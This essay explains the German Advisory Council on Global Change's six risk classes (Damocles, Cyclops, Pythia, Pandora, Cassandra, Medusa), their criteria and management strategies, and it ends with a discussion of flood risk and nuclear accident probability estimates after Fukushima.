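# The six risk classes of the German Advisory Council on Global Change: Damocles, Cyclops, Pythia, Pandora, Cassandra and Medusa

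## The 1998 report and the problem it tried to solve

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU, from its German name) is an independent board of scientists that advises the German federal government. In its annual report for 1998, the Council sorted global environmental risks into six classes, named each after a figure from Greek myth, and recommended a separate strategy for each. Ortwin Renn and Andreas Klinke, who did most of the work on the classes, revised the scheme in their own papers between 1999 and 2002.

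The Council has advised the German government since 1992, the year of the United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. The government wanted scientific support for the policies that came out of Rio, and it receives one report a year on an issue in global environmental change. Each report should analyse current trends, give concrete advice on how to avoid mistakes, and point out where research is missing. The federal government described the arrangement in these terms when it sent parliament its reply to the 1998 report, with the report's full text attached (Bundesregierung, 2000). The mandate set the annual schedule and the general field, but the Council chose risk as the subject for 1998. It then had twelve members under the physicist Hans-Joachim Schellnhuber, including several economists, a lawyer, a psychologist, a physician and the sociologist Renn.

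The Council gave two reasons for its choice. First, many dangers were neither certain nor possible to rule out, such as a failure of the Gulf Stream or new epidemics caused by crowded cities and constant travel. Second, uncertainty was being exploited on all sides of the public dispute over risk. The Council complained that politicians used it as an excuse for doing nothing, while others used the smallest doubt to justify excessive precautions. The WBGU report, titled *World in Transition* in English, aimed to make the management of global risks more effective, efficient and objective by classifying the risks and then attaching methods and tools to each class, so that governments could set priorities. The Council limited itself to risks that involve the environment and reach beyond one country. It said the report was not about genetic engineering, nuclear energy or volcanoes, which served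 only to illustrate the classes.

People have mostly learned to deal with hazards by trial and error, and the Council thought that global risks had made this irresponsible. The ancient Greeks cut down their forests and ruined soils that have still not recovered, but the damage stayed in Greece. Even the first error could be unacceptable if it led to the collapse of an ocean current or a worldwide influenza like that of 1918. But nobody can guard against everything, and a society that refuses all risk gives up innovations it will need later. The Council quoted the American social scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that taking no risk was the highest risk of all.

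The Council therefore needed a way to decide where and how to be careful. It rejected a single rule for all cases because risks differ too much in kind, and countries differ in their values and level of development. But it thought that a new strategy for every activity would overburden risk policy. The environmental news service edie put this more strongly in its coverage of the publication, writing that a separate strategy for each conceivable risk "would paralyse societal development". Toxicologists already sorted hazards into types, and the Council proposed to do the same on a larger scale.

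The Council sorted risks into six classes using eight criteria, including probability, damage and how long the damage lasts. Even if each criterion could only be high or low, there would be 256 possible combinations. Klinke and Renn (1999) explain in *Prometheus Unbound* that some criteria are closely linked and that other combinations have few or no real examples, so they kept the patterns in which a risk reaches an extreme value on at least one criterion. Six was therefore a practical choice, and another group of scientists might have settled on five or eight.

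### Probability times damage

The standard way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of a harmful event by the damage it would do:

expected damage = probability × damage

A hypothetical chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. Its expected damage is 1/10,000 × 10,000, or one death a year. A hypothetical stretch of road where one person a year dies on average has the same expected damage. On this formula alone, the two deserve the same effort and money.

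The Council found it sensible and appropriate to multiply probability by extent of damage for a large group of risks, those where both factors are fairly small and well known, provided that the analyst also considers how widely the values scatter. Engineers and insurers had done this for years. Klinke and Renn agree that the product comes close to the "objective" threat for ordinary risks. For such cases, they accept decision analysts' usual advice to weigh risk against benefit and not to give extra weight to avoiding a large loss merely because it is large.

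The plant and the road still differ in ways that matter to a government. The road will hardly ever kill more than five people in a year, and the local hospital can cope with that. The plant will almost certainly kill nobody in a given year, but an accident there would overwhelm any hospital. Better ambulances are therefore a reasonable response to the danger on the road, while it makes more sense to reduce the amount of poison stored at the plant.

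They also differ in how easily anyone can check the expected damage. Over fifty years the road should produce about fifty deaths. If its true rate were ten times higher, there would be about five hundred, and the mistake would be obvious much sooner. The plant has a 99.5 per cent chance of running for fifty years without an accident. If the engineers were wrong and the yearly probability were really one in 1,000, the expected damage would be ten deaths a year, but the chance of fifty years without an accident would still be about 95 per cent. A clean record would therefore do very little to show which figure is right. The formula takes the probability as given, although for rare disasters it is often the least reliable part of the calculation.

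Risks also differ in who gets to decide on them, as an example in the Council's report shows. A train passenger is less likely to die than a car driver, but a rail accident kills more people at once. The Council saw the same trade-off between individual safety and the size of a possible catastrophe in much of modern technology, and in a far more dramatic form in nuclear power and large chemical works. A driver can choose whether to take the car, but the neighbours of a reactor cannot each choose whether to have it. That decision is collective, so it matters who gets the electricity and who bears the danger.

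The formula can reasonably be defended only when there are many plants and their accidents are independent. Deaths count equally whatever their cause, and over enough such plants the average would show up in the statistics, as it does for road accidents. This defence doesn't apply to the climate or the Gulf Stream, because there is only one of each and so no average to take.

Klinke and Renn make a slightly different argument. They write that aversion to risk is "absolutely appropriate" outside the range of ordinary risks, because human knowledge has reached its limits there and bad surprises remain possible. This argument is good where the probability is doubtful, but weaker where the probability is well established and only the size of the disaster is unusual. Someone who fears one accident with 10,000 victims more than 10,000 accidents with one victim each does so because of what they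 value, and more research would not change that.

### The quarrel of the 1990s

Klinke and Renn trace the conflict over risk to 1986, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and a fire in a chemical warehouse at Basel polluted the Rhine. Until then, they say, most Americans and Europeans disliked large technical plants but thought them necessary. Afterwards many people stopped trusting the official experts, and rival experts challenged the official assessments. The technical side responded at the tenth anniversaries. At a conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1996, participants argued over whether Chernobyl had caused any cancers beyond curable thyroid cancer; if it had not, the victims would number a few hundred at worst. The Rhine had suffered hardly any major long-term damage. This history relies heavily on Renn's own earlier articles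 and generalizes very broadly about public opinion on two continents. In the case of BSE, the cattle disease, by contrast, British farms had fed the remains of dead animals to cows without regard for the danger. By 1998 the Council had to reckon with a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people, but could not say how probable an infection was or how extensive the harm might be.

Supporters of risk calculation wanted regulators to measure probability and damage and act in proportion to the result, while supporters of precaution wanted them to act on a well-founded suspicion, before the numbers were available. Klinke and Renn observe that by the end of the decade people in the field were recommending a combination of the two, but had no clear idea how to combine them. The Council tried to solve this problem with its classes. What is known and unknown about a risk determines its class,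 and the class determines whether calculation, precaution or public discussion should be the main approach.

### How the scheme was published

The German report, *Welt im Wandel: Strategien zur Bewältigung globaler Umweltrisiken*, is the Council's annual report for 1998. The federal government sent it to parliament in April 2000 with a reply that welcomed the new way of looking at risk but promised only to examine the recommendations one by one. Springer published the English edition in 2000, in the series *World in Transition*. WBGU's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000), a short chapter in that edition, introduces the classes. The dates cause some confusion because the English volume carries both 1998 and 2000, and Klinke and Renn cite the report under 1999.

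*Prometheus Unbound* came out in November 1999 as working paper no. 153 of the centre for technology assessment in Stuttgart, where Renn and Klinke both worked. In a footnote, they say that Renn, as a member of the Council, and Klinke, as an associate researcher, were "basically responsible" for the classification and the management strategies. The Council's own lists confirm the two positions, with Klinke on the scientific staff. The lists do not show who contributed what, and the report appeared in the name of the whole Council. Klinke and Renn published another paper in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2001. *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn 2002), the last of the series, appeared in the sixth issue of *Risk Analysis* for that year, on pages 1071 to 1094. Its subtitle names three kinds of strategy: risk-based, precaution-based and discourse-based.

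### The six classes at a glance

The ratings below come from *Prometheus Unbound*. In its own table, the Council rated probability and damage only "rather high" for Cassandra and "rather low" for Medusa.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Further criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | low | high | none decisive | nuclear power plants |
| Cyclops | uncertain | high | none decisive | earthquakes |
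| Pythia | uncertain | uncertain | none decisive | BSE |
| Pandora's Box | uncertain | uncertain | damage lasts very long | persistent organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | high | high | long delay before the damage | gradual climate change caused by humans |
| Medusa | low | low | strong public fear and protest | electromagnetic fields |

Klinke and Renn chose Greek myths because they read them as a record of an earlier society's experience with radical change. They hoped such strong images would help people understand modern risks, but warned that nobody can draw simple recipes for managing technology from a myth.

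## The criteria and the three areas

The six classes rest on eight criteria. Two of them, damage and probability, come from the old formula for risk. The other six cover what that formula leaves out: how much remains unknown, how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it, how late it appears, and how people react. The Council also used the criteria to sort risks into three broader areas: those that need only routine management, those that need special care, and those that nobody should run.

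### The eight criteria of 1998–99

Damage potential is the amount of harm a hazard can cause, measured in natural units such as deaths or lost production. In the full German text, which the Bundesregierung (2000) printed with its reply, the Council counts as harm any result of an activity or event that most people would intuitively call bad. Strictly speaking, the possible harm is always infinite, because one can always imagine a worse course of events, but the Council thought analysts could still set sensible limits in practice. For example, a car crash can do less harm than an explosion in a store of chlorine gas.

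Probability of occurrence is the estimated relative frequency of a given harm. An accident that happens once in 1,000 years on average may come tomorrow or in 10,000 years. Sometimes the uncertainty is about who will be harmed rather than when. Of two people who smoke ten cigarettes a day, one may get lung cancer and the other not. An event that is certain to happen does not count as a risk, however bad it is, so the Council left out the oil residues that ships routinely discharge into the sea.

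Incertitude covers everything unknown about a risk that its probability does not express. Suppose two laboratories study the same pesticide, and one estimates the yearly chance of poisoning at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in a million. Averaging the two would give a single probability but hide how uncertain it is.

Ubiquity is how widely the possible damage spreads, and persistency is how long it lasts. Persistent organic pollutants, long-lived chemicals such as the pesticide DDT, rate high on both. Other hazards rate high on only one, such as a worldwide influenza that may pass in a few years. The soils that the ancient Greeks ruined are still poor, but they lie in one country. Klinke and Renn link ubiquity to justice among people alive today and persistency to justice between generations.

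Irreversibility means that nobody can restore the state that existed before the damage. People can replant a forest or clean polluted water, but they cannot bring back an extinct species. Persistent damage can be reversible. For example, a lake may stay polluted for decades only because nobody pays to clean it.

A delay effect is a long gap between the triggering event and the damage, caused by physical, chemical or biological processes. A worker who breathes in asbestos dust, for example, may fall ill decades later. Delay differs from persistency, which is how long the damage lasts once it begins.

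Mobilization potential is how far a risk provokes distress, conflict and political protest. Klinke and Renn trace it to violated interests and values, and in particular to perceived unfairness in who benefits and who bears the risk. For example, a town might protest against an incinerator for other towns' waste. Unlike the other seven criteria, this one depends on how people respond to the risk, so an engineer could not assess it by studying the incinerator's filters and smoke.

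To draw up the list, the Council surveyed experts, reviewed the research on risk perception and looked at practice in other countries. Risk-perception researchers ask ordinary people what troubles them about a hazard, and the answers go well beyond the number of deaths. Klinke and Renn derive the six additional criteria from this research. They add that several countries, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland, already used such criteria or had proposals to do so.

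Because of this mixed origin, the criteria have no common unit. Adding the lifetime of a poison in soil to the size of a demonstration, for example, would make little sense. The classes do not depend on such a sum, and mild values on some criteria do not cancel out an extreme value on another.

### The ninth criterion

Klinke and Renn (2001), in *Precautionary principle and discursive strategies*, still used the same eight criteria. In their 2002 paper they added a ninth, violation of equity, which concerns the gap between those who enjoy the benefits of an activity and those who bear its risks. They also divided mobilization potential into four elements: inequity, psychological distress, social conflict and spill-over. Spill-over means that a loss in one field affects others. After a scandal over one contaminated food, for instance, shoppers may avoid similar foods that are safe and stop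 trusting the authority that inspects them.

The new criterion corrected a weakness in the 1999 version, which treated unfairness mainly as something that people perceived and might protest against. If a poor village breathed smoke from a distant city's power station but had no lawyers or newspaper, the unfairness might have rated low. Under the 2002 version, an analyst can record the unfair distribution even if nobody complains.

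Inequity now appears twice, however, as a separate criterion and as an element of mobilization. This makes sense if the criterion refers to the actual distribution and the element to people's feeling that the distribution is unfair. Otherwise, an analyst would count the same injustice twice. Adding the criterion also had little effect on the six classes, since none of them is defined by inequity.

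### Public concerns and expert measurement

Much of the list reflects public concerns, but Klinke and Renn did not want the public to do the rating. They use public concerns to select the criteria and have experts measure how a particular risk performs on each one. For example, people who live near a planned landfill may worry that its poisons will still be in the ground when their grandchildren grow up, which is a reason to make persistency a criterion. How long the poisons last is a factual question for chemists, but chemists have no special authority to decide whether the effect on later generations matters.

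The 1998 report, as the German government printed it, already laid the basis for this rule by separating factual knowledge about a risk from the knowledge people need to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The Council wanted scientists to determine the range of defensible factual claims, arguing that false knowledge makes people suffer and die. It worried that if the line between findings and conjecture blurred, any fear, however absurd, could appear justified. It gave experts no such authority over acceptability, holding that nobody can prove by logic that nuclear power or a waste incinerator is acceptable or unacceptable.

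Constructivists, who regard risks as products of social judgement, object that measuring risks is no more neutral than choosing criteria. For example, if a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, someone has to decide how to extend the results to the tiny doses in drinking water, and several curves may fit the data equally well. Constructivists see the experts' choice of curve as a judgement, and believe the public has as much right to take part in it as in choosing the criteria.

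Realists, who hold that a risk exists whether or not anyone worries about it, object to the public's role in setting the criteria. They argue that lay people often fear the wrong things, so a government that bases its criteria on public concerns may spend heavily on frightening hazards and neglect deadlier ones.

Klinke and Renn reply to both that risk has a dual nature. A risk exists partly in people's minds, because it concerns harm that has not happened yet and people choose which possible harms to care about. But the harm is real if it happens, whatever people believed beforehand. Klinke and Renn therefore want risk evaluation to include both social judgement and scientific measurement.

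The reply works fairly well against the realists. Even someone who only counts deaths has decided that deaths matter and that lost landscapes, for example, do not, so realists also have to choose criteria. The worry about misspent money still applies to mobilization potential, because public fear alone can give a risk a high rating on that criterion. Experts can measure the fear properly, for example with surveys, but it may still be unfounded.

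The reply is weaker against the constructivists, because it shows that a measurement can be wrong but not that experts measure without making value judgements. The Council admitted that there is no single clear method for determining probabilities, and that safety analysts use subjective estimates when past data are scarce. The division of labour is therefore easiest to defend if experts state which assumptions they chose and how the result would change under different ones.

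### The components of incertitude

"Uncertain" can mean several things, and the vocabulary changed between 1998 and 2002. The Bundesregierung text of the 1998 report uses "ignorance" for cases in which neither the possible harm nor its probability is known. In the 1950s, for example, nobody knew what CFCs, which were used as coolants, would do to the ozone layer. The Council called a risk "indeterminate" if the damage was largely known but nobody could reliably estimate the probability. Where analysts have some evidence on both, the Council spoke of the certainty of assessment, which is higher the better they know the whole distribution of probabilities and damages. Statistical uncertainty is doubt that they can quantify, for instance with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

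The 2002 paper divides incertitude into four components: variability, measurement error, indeterminacy and lack of knowledge. A hypothetical weedkiller can illustrate all four.

Variability means that people, animals or places react differently to the same thing. One person drinks water with a trace of the weedkiller and stays well, while another falls ill. More research can describe these differences but cannot remove them.

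Measurement error comes from poor instruments, small samples and doubtful extrapolation from one case to another. If the manufacturer tested the weedkiller on fifty rats at high doses, the estimate for people at low doses may be far from the truth. Larger and better studies can reduce this error.

Indeterminacy means that the outcome depends on chance, or on a process so sensitive that it behaves like chance. The weedkiller may reach the river only if a storm follows within a day of spraying, and no amount of research would let a farmer predict the weather on a particular day five years ahead. In 1998, the Council used "indeterminate" differently, for any risk with known damage and unknown probability.

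Lack of knowledge covers harm that nobody has looked for or been able to measure, and influences that researchers left out when they defined their subject. The weedkiller might be harmless to people but destroy a soil fungus that nobody thought to test. The confidence intervals from the rat study don't account for that possibility. Research may remove this kind of uncertainty, but nobody can know in advance which studies are needed.

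An official who hears only that the weedkiller is "uncertain" cannot tell whether to pay for a larger study, protect the most sensitive people or keep the weedkiller out of places where unexpected harm would be hard to reverse.

### The dispute over genetically modified crops

The Council's members disagreed over the risks of genetically modified crops, and the two camps had been judging different components of incertitude. When they separated the components, each camp could understand how the other had reached its verdict, but neither changed its own.

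Suppose such a dispute arises over maize into which breeders have put a foreign gene. One scientist sees in field trials that the gene rarely reaches wild plants and that the results hardly differ between trials, and concludes that the uncertainty is small. Another thinks of horizontal gene transfer, in which genes pass between organisms other than from parent to offspring. She asks what the gene might do in soil bacteria that nobody has examined, and concludes that the uncertainty is large. Each may be right about the component they have in mind. The Council was actively considering horizontal transfer, and the Bundesregierung text lists a study of it by a geneticist from Bielefeld among the contributions to the report.

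The episode is a single anecdote from people who favoured the scheme, but it suggests that experts can share all the data and still reach opposite verdicts because they are answering different questions. People often wrongly assume that one side must have the facts wrong. Klinke and Renn suggest Delphi procedures as one way to overcome superficial disagreements. In these, experts usually answer questionnaires in several rounds and see one another's replies. But if one expert has estimated the measurement error and another has judged the lack of knowledge, moving both towards a common figure would only conceal the problem, so the first step must be to find out what each has estimated.

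The verdicts stayed the same. Better trials can settle a dispute about measurement error, but not how much weight to give to harm that nobody has yet imagined, which depends partly on how much a person values the possible benefits and how far they trust later corrections. Klinke and Renn later treated the existence of several legitimate readings of the same data as a separate problem, which they called ambiguity. Despite the disagreement, the Council jointly placed the release of certain genetically modified plants in the Pythia class, for which both probability and damage are uncertain.

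### Normal, transitional and prohibited

Before assigning a risk to a class, the Council determines which of three areas it falls in. Risks in the normal area need only routine management, risks in the transitional area need special strategies, and risks in the prohibited area must not be taken. The Council's English edition uses the word "transitional", while Klinke and Renn call the transitional and prohibited areas "intermediate" and "intolerable".

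The first two areas differ as follows in the 1998 report.

| Feature | Normal area | Transitional area |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the distribution of probabilities | low | high |
| Damage potential | rather low | high |
| Probability of occurrence | low to medium | high, close to 1 |
| Range of variation in damage and probability | small | large |
| Persistency and ubiquity | low | especially high |
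| Reversibility | largely reversible | largely irreversible |
| Potential for conflict and mobilization | low | high |

A normal risk has all the features in its column. A single feature from the other column is enough to put a risk in the transitional area. Persistency, ubiquity and irreversibility count only if there is a well-founded suspicion that the supposed cause leads to the damage. Without this condition, almost any long-lived and widely used material would need special treatment.

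The Council expected most risks to fall into the normal area. It thought existing law mostly sufficed for these risks, at least in Europe and many other countries, and that governments could even consider further deregulation. It compared the position of risk policy in the transitional area to a yellow traffic light.

A risk enters the prohibited area if it also offers little benefit or if the product of probability and damage becomes extreme. For such risks, the Council demanded unconditional reduction and, in the extreme case, an immediate ban or a moratorium. The German federal government summarized this more mildly in its reply and allowed an exception where society agrees to run the risk for the sake of the opportunities. Benefit matters a great deal here, although none of the eight criteria covers it. The same physical hazard could fall in the transitional area if it comes with a valuable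 medicine and in the prohibited area if it comes with a new food colouring.

The Council's examples are ordinary hydroelectric plants and household waste dumps for the normal area, dams and hazardous waste dumps for the transitional area, and a collapse of the ocean circulation and a nuclear winter for the prohibited area. Many hydroelectric plants have a dam, so the Council presumably meant small plants for the normal area and large reservoirs for the transitional area. A ban on a collapse of the ocean circulation can apply only to the human activities that might cause it.

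### The diagram and its Swiss model

The Council drew the three areas in a diagram. The horizontal axis shows the damage, from zero towards infinity, and the vertical axis shows the probability, from zero to one. The normal area lies in the corner where both are small. The prohibited area lies towards high damage and high probability, and the transitional area lies between them.

Klinke and Renn write that many countries distinguish three categories of this kind, citing a 1994 work by von Piechowski. The 1998 report also contains a diagram of acceptance areas for risks, taken from a handbook to the Swiss ordinance on major accidents. The Council extended this existing approach to global environmental risks and added criteria that an accident diagram does not normally include.

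The diagram's two axes are not enough to show those additional criteria. Meeting one of the transitional conditions does not imply that a risk's product of probability and damage is also in the transitional area, although the Council says it usually is. A poison that lasts for centuries has high persistency, but the expected number of deaths may still be small. Electromagnetic fields are a clearer case. The Council placed them at the edge of the normal area on probability and damage, and they needed special treatment mainly because people were afraid of them. The diagram is therefore better as an illustration than as a tool for sorting risks. The Council also gave no figures for the borders, and Klinke and Renn left the thresholds to deliberation.

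The areas and the classes also do not match as neatly as the order of the steps suggests. The Council's procedure assigns classes to risks in the transitional area, but its table puts the collapse of the ocean circulation, an example of a risk in the prohibited area, in the Cyclops class. A sensible reading, based on the government's reply, is that a risk's class does not by itself determine whether it is acceptable.

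### Risk neutrality and risk aversion

The area affects how much weight decision-makers should give to a possible disaster. Suppose a pipeline fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a €1 billion loss, so the expected loss is €1 million a year. A risk-neutral owner will pay up to €1 million a year to remove the fault. A risk-averse owner will pay more, perhaps €3 million, to avoid the chance of such a large loss.

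Risk neutrality suits the normal area because, over many small, well-understood risks, total losses end up close to what was expected. A government that paid three times the expected loss to remove each one would spend three times what the accidents would have cost it, and the money could have prevented more harm elsewhere.

The calculation becomes less reliable in the other two areas. Suppose that the engineers are only 90 per cent confident in the figure of 1 in 1,000, and see a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. The average probability is then:

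0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

The expected loss rises to €2.9 million a year. Even a risk-neutral owner should now pay almost as much as the risk-averse owner was willing to pay before. Some caution that looks excessive is therefore just a correct allowance for measurement error. Genuine risk aversion is caution beyond that allowance, and it is easiest to justify when the loss would be too large or too permanent for anyone to repair or compensate.

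Even the second calculation fails when knowledge is lacking, because nobody can estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of. Klinke and Renn therefore reject a simple balance of risks and benefits outside the normal area and call for precaution there, including new rules on liability, containment of the danger and avoidance of the risk.

Risk aversion gives much less guidance when every option could end badly. A country that stops using DDT releases less of a persistent poison, but it may lose a way to control the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A cautious government still has to compare the two dangers, so it needs whatever estimates of probability and damage it can get.

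## Sword of Damocles and Cyclops: the possible damage is known

Experts can describe the worst case fairly well for risks in two of the six classes, Sword of Damocles and Cyclops. They also know that the probability is low for Sword of Damocles risks, but they do not know the probability for Cyclops risks. Klinke and Renn recommend mainly risk-based management for both classes, with some precaution added for Cyclops.

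### The sword and the single eye

In the Greek story, a king invited Damocles to a banquet and seated him under a sharp sword that hung by a very thin thread. The thread doesn't break in the story, but it could have broken at any moment, however unlikely that was. The Damocles class contains risks with a very high damage potential and a very low probability, and analysts know both relatively well. The examples are nuclear power plants, large chemical works, dams and meteorite impacts. The Bundesregierung summary of the scheme adds that, compared with other risks, scientists have largely worked out how such damage could happen.

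The Cyclopes were giants with a single eye, so they saw only one side of things and had no sense of depth. In the Cyclops class, analysts can estimate the maximum damage, but the probability is largely uncertain. The image would fit a known probability with unknown damage equally well, but the Council made no class for that.

Klinke and Renn's examples of Cyclops are earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, AIDS and other infectious diseases, nuclear early-warning systems, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Bundesregierung list also includes droughts, low doses of carcinogens and a collapse of the Gulf Stream.

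The probability can be uncertain for different reasons. With earthquakes, scientists may know too little about the causes, or may not have watched a fault for long enough to see whether it moves at regular intervals. With AIDS, the probability depends on how people behave, and behaviour changes. The same is true of missile early-warning systems. Klinke and Renn cite a 1997 study by the Peace Research Institute in Frankfurt, which found that human behaviour had caused considerable faults in the operation and maintenance of the Russian system. The damage from a nuclear war started by a false alarm is roughly known, but there is no series of past cases from which to calculate how likely such a war is.

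### The order of the strategies

Klinke and Renn rank the strategies for each class and attach instruments to them.

| Priority | Sword of Damocles | Cyclops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Reduce the disaster potential:** research on substitutes, subsidies for safer alternatives, technical measures, containment, strict liability, an international authority for safety standards | **Find the probability:** research, monitoring by national risk centres, a network linking these centres, an international risk board |
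| 2 | **Increase resilience:** licensing, monitoring, training, redundancy, dispersal of plants, international control and liability | **Prevent surprises:** strict liability, compulsory insurance, licensing, monitoring, training, barriers against spread |
| 3 | **Manage emergencies:** training, protective technology, international emergency groups | **Manage emergencies:** the same instruments |

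A nuclear reactor shows why reducing the size of the disaster comes first for Damocles. The operator can make a meltdown rarer, for example by adding another cooling pump, or less harmful, with a smaller core or a stronger containment building. If each option halves the expected damage, they are worth the same under the old formula. But an inspector can check that a core holds half as much fuel, while nobody can observe that a meltdown has become half as likely. The smaller core also helps even if the engineers have overlooked a way the accident could start.

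Resilience is the ability to withstand surprises, and a plant gets it from spare systems and safety margins. It comes second because a large disaster remains possible. Emergency plans come third because they only limit the damage after an accident. Klinke and Renn don't dismiss them, but they don't want a government to rely on evacuation plans when it could have had a less dangerous plant.

This reasoning fits reactors, chemical works and dams better than meteorites, whose size no one can control. Klinke and Renn list international coordination to avert the hazard under the first strategy, but deflecting an asteroid mainly lowers the probability of an impact.

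The first strategy for Cyclops risks is to estimate the probability, because it is unknown. Without an estimate, a city on a fault can't tell whether to rebuild its schools this decade or over the next hundred years. If the research succeeds, the risk can leave the class. This strategy is much less promising for false alarms and weapons, where more research may never produce a reliable frequency, so those risks have to be managed mainly through the second strategy.

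### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the damage even if nobody was negligent. According to the Bundesregierung account, the Council wanted to extend this rule internationally because people who expect to pay for damage try to prevent it. The effect is stronger if they can insure themselves. Insurers then employ experts to assess the risk and set premiums accordingly, so the owner of a safer plant pays less. If no insurer will cover an activity, it may stop. If the state wants it to continue, it has to limit the liability.

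The federal government agreed that wider strict liability could help, and wanted it to cover areas outside any state's territory, such as Antarctica. But the exception for uninsurable activities is large. A limit on liability leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for the remaining damage, and it weakens the operator's reason to prevent the largest disasters, which are the ones that put a risk in the Damocles class.

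Insurance has to be compulsory because a company can go bankrupt. A firm with €10 million that causes €1 billion of damage can pay its victims only one per cent of what it owes, so liability alone gives it little reason to worry about the other 99 per cent. Under certain conditions, Klinke and Renn would require those who create a risk to buy insurance. They mention floods and housing estates, so presumably a developer who builds houses on a flood plain would have to buy cover.

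Cyclops risks are difficult to insure because the insurer has to set a premium before anyone knows how probable the damage is. The insurer may refuse cover, or it may charge more because of the uncertainty, which would give the developer a reason to pay for better measurements. Liability and liability insurance also require someone who can be held responsible. Nobody is liable for an earthquake, though the owner of a badly built block of flats can be liable if it collapses in one.

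### Floods on both sides of the border

In 1999 Klinke and Renn put all floods in the Cyclops class. In their 2002 paper they moved floods that recur regularly to Damocles and left the rest in Cyclops. Floods are a good test of the boundary between the two classes because they do the same harm in both.

Suppose that a town has measured its river for 150 years. The record should contain seven or eight floods of the size that comes once in 20 years on average, so engineers can estimate their frequency quite well. A flood that comes once in 100 years is harder. The chance that the record contains none at all is:

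0.99^150 ≈ 0.22

Engineers have to extrapolate to estimate a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. Even on a well-measured river, they therefore have the least evidence about the probability of the floods that do the most damage.

The record also becomes less useful if the river changes. Towns upstream may build on meadows that used to absorb the water, or the climate may bring heavier rain. Klinke and Renn include continuously changing probabilities in their description of Cyclops, so a river could move from Damocles to Cyclops even if it was first classified correctly. Which of the two classes it belongs to depends on how long the record is and whether it still applies.

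The town doesn't always have to know which class its flood risk belongs to. Keeping new houses off the lowest land reduces the possible damage whether the flood comes every 100 years or every 300. The class matters more for expensive measures such as a higher dyke, because the town needs a probability to decide how high to build.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Nuclear power is the standard example of Damocles, so its probability ought to be low and known. The industry calculates it by probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes an early example from 1966. General Electric reasoned that a reactor had three major subsystems and that each would fail once in 100 years, which gave a catastrophic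 failure once in a million years:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

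Raju compared the manufacturers' results with the record of commercial reactors up to the end of 2012. He counted eight reactors with core damage, meaning that a significant amount of fuel had melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald, and three at Fukushima. Commercial reactors had by then run for a total of 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Rose and Sweeting (2016) made their own estimate from data compiled by the *Guardian* and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* extends the count to the end of 2021, with ten events in more than 19,000 reactor-years.

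| Source of the figure | One core-damage accident in |
|---|---|
| Calculated, Russian VVER at Kudankulam in India | 10 million reactor-years |
| Calculated, Westinghouse AP1000 | 2 million |
| Calculated, Areva EPR | 1.4 million |
| Goal of the US regulator | 10,000 |
| Observed, Rose and Sweeting | 3,704 |
| Observed, Raju, Fukushima counted once | 2,541 |
| Observed, Raju, Fukushima counted as three | 1,906 |
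| Observed, Visualizing Energy, Fukushima counted once | about 1,900 |

The observed figures differ by a factor of two, mainly because the researchers count different events. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, for example, 50 kilograms of fuel melted, a much smaller accident than Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency also publishes no complete list of accidents, which adds to the disagreement. But the calculated figures for new reactors are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the observed ones. If the EPR's figure had applied to every reactor in the world, there would have been about a 1 per cent chance of at least one such accident by 2012. Even at the US regulator's goal of one in 10,000, the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 200.

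Raju concludes that the calculations can't be right. He began by treating all accident rates as equally plausible, then updated with the record. With Fukushima counted once, the probability that the true rate was as low as the EPR's figure was 3 in a billion billion. When he allowed for safety improving over time, it was still only 1 in 100 billion.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because one of Raju's assumptions largely rules out the manufacturers' figure in advance. He assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early days of the industry. In his model, the rate at the end could therefore be at most about 12 times lower than the average over the whole period. Starting from one in 2,541, that is roughly one in 32,000, still far higher than one in 1.4 million. Raju's analysis is strong evidence against applying such figures to the reactors that have run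 so far. It can't rule out that a new design is 500 times safer, but nobody has enough operating experience to confirm such a claim.

Probabilistic safety analysts make much the same point in their defence. Severe accidents are so rare, and reactors so different, that a worldwide average is a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant and site. There are far more data on pumps, valves and generators, so analysts use those to estimate the risk for the whole plant. A modern assessment should also include common causes of failure, such as a flood that reaches every generator, instead of simply multiplying probabilities as General Electric did. Even when its total is wrong, the method can show which part of a plant most needs improvement.

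This defends the method well but the final number less well. An assessment can include a tsunami only if someone thinks of it and estimates its height and frequency reasonably well, and those are Cyclops problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recognized this weakness early. By 1978 it no longer regarded the overall risk estimates in its first large study of this kind, the 1975 Rasmussen report, as reliable. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes a 2003 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study's sound advice to "keep actual historical risk experience in mind" when judging safety.

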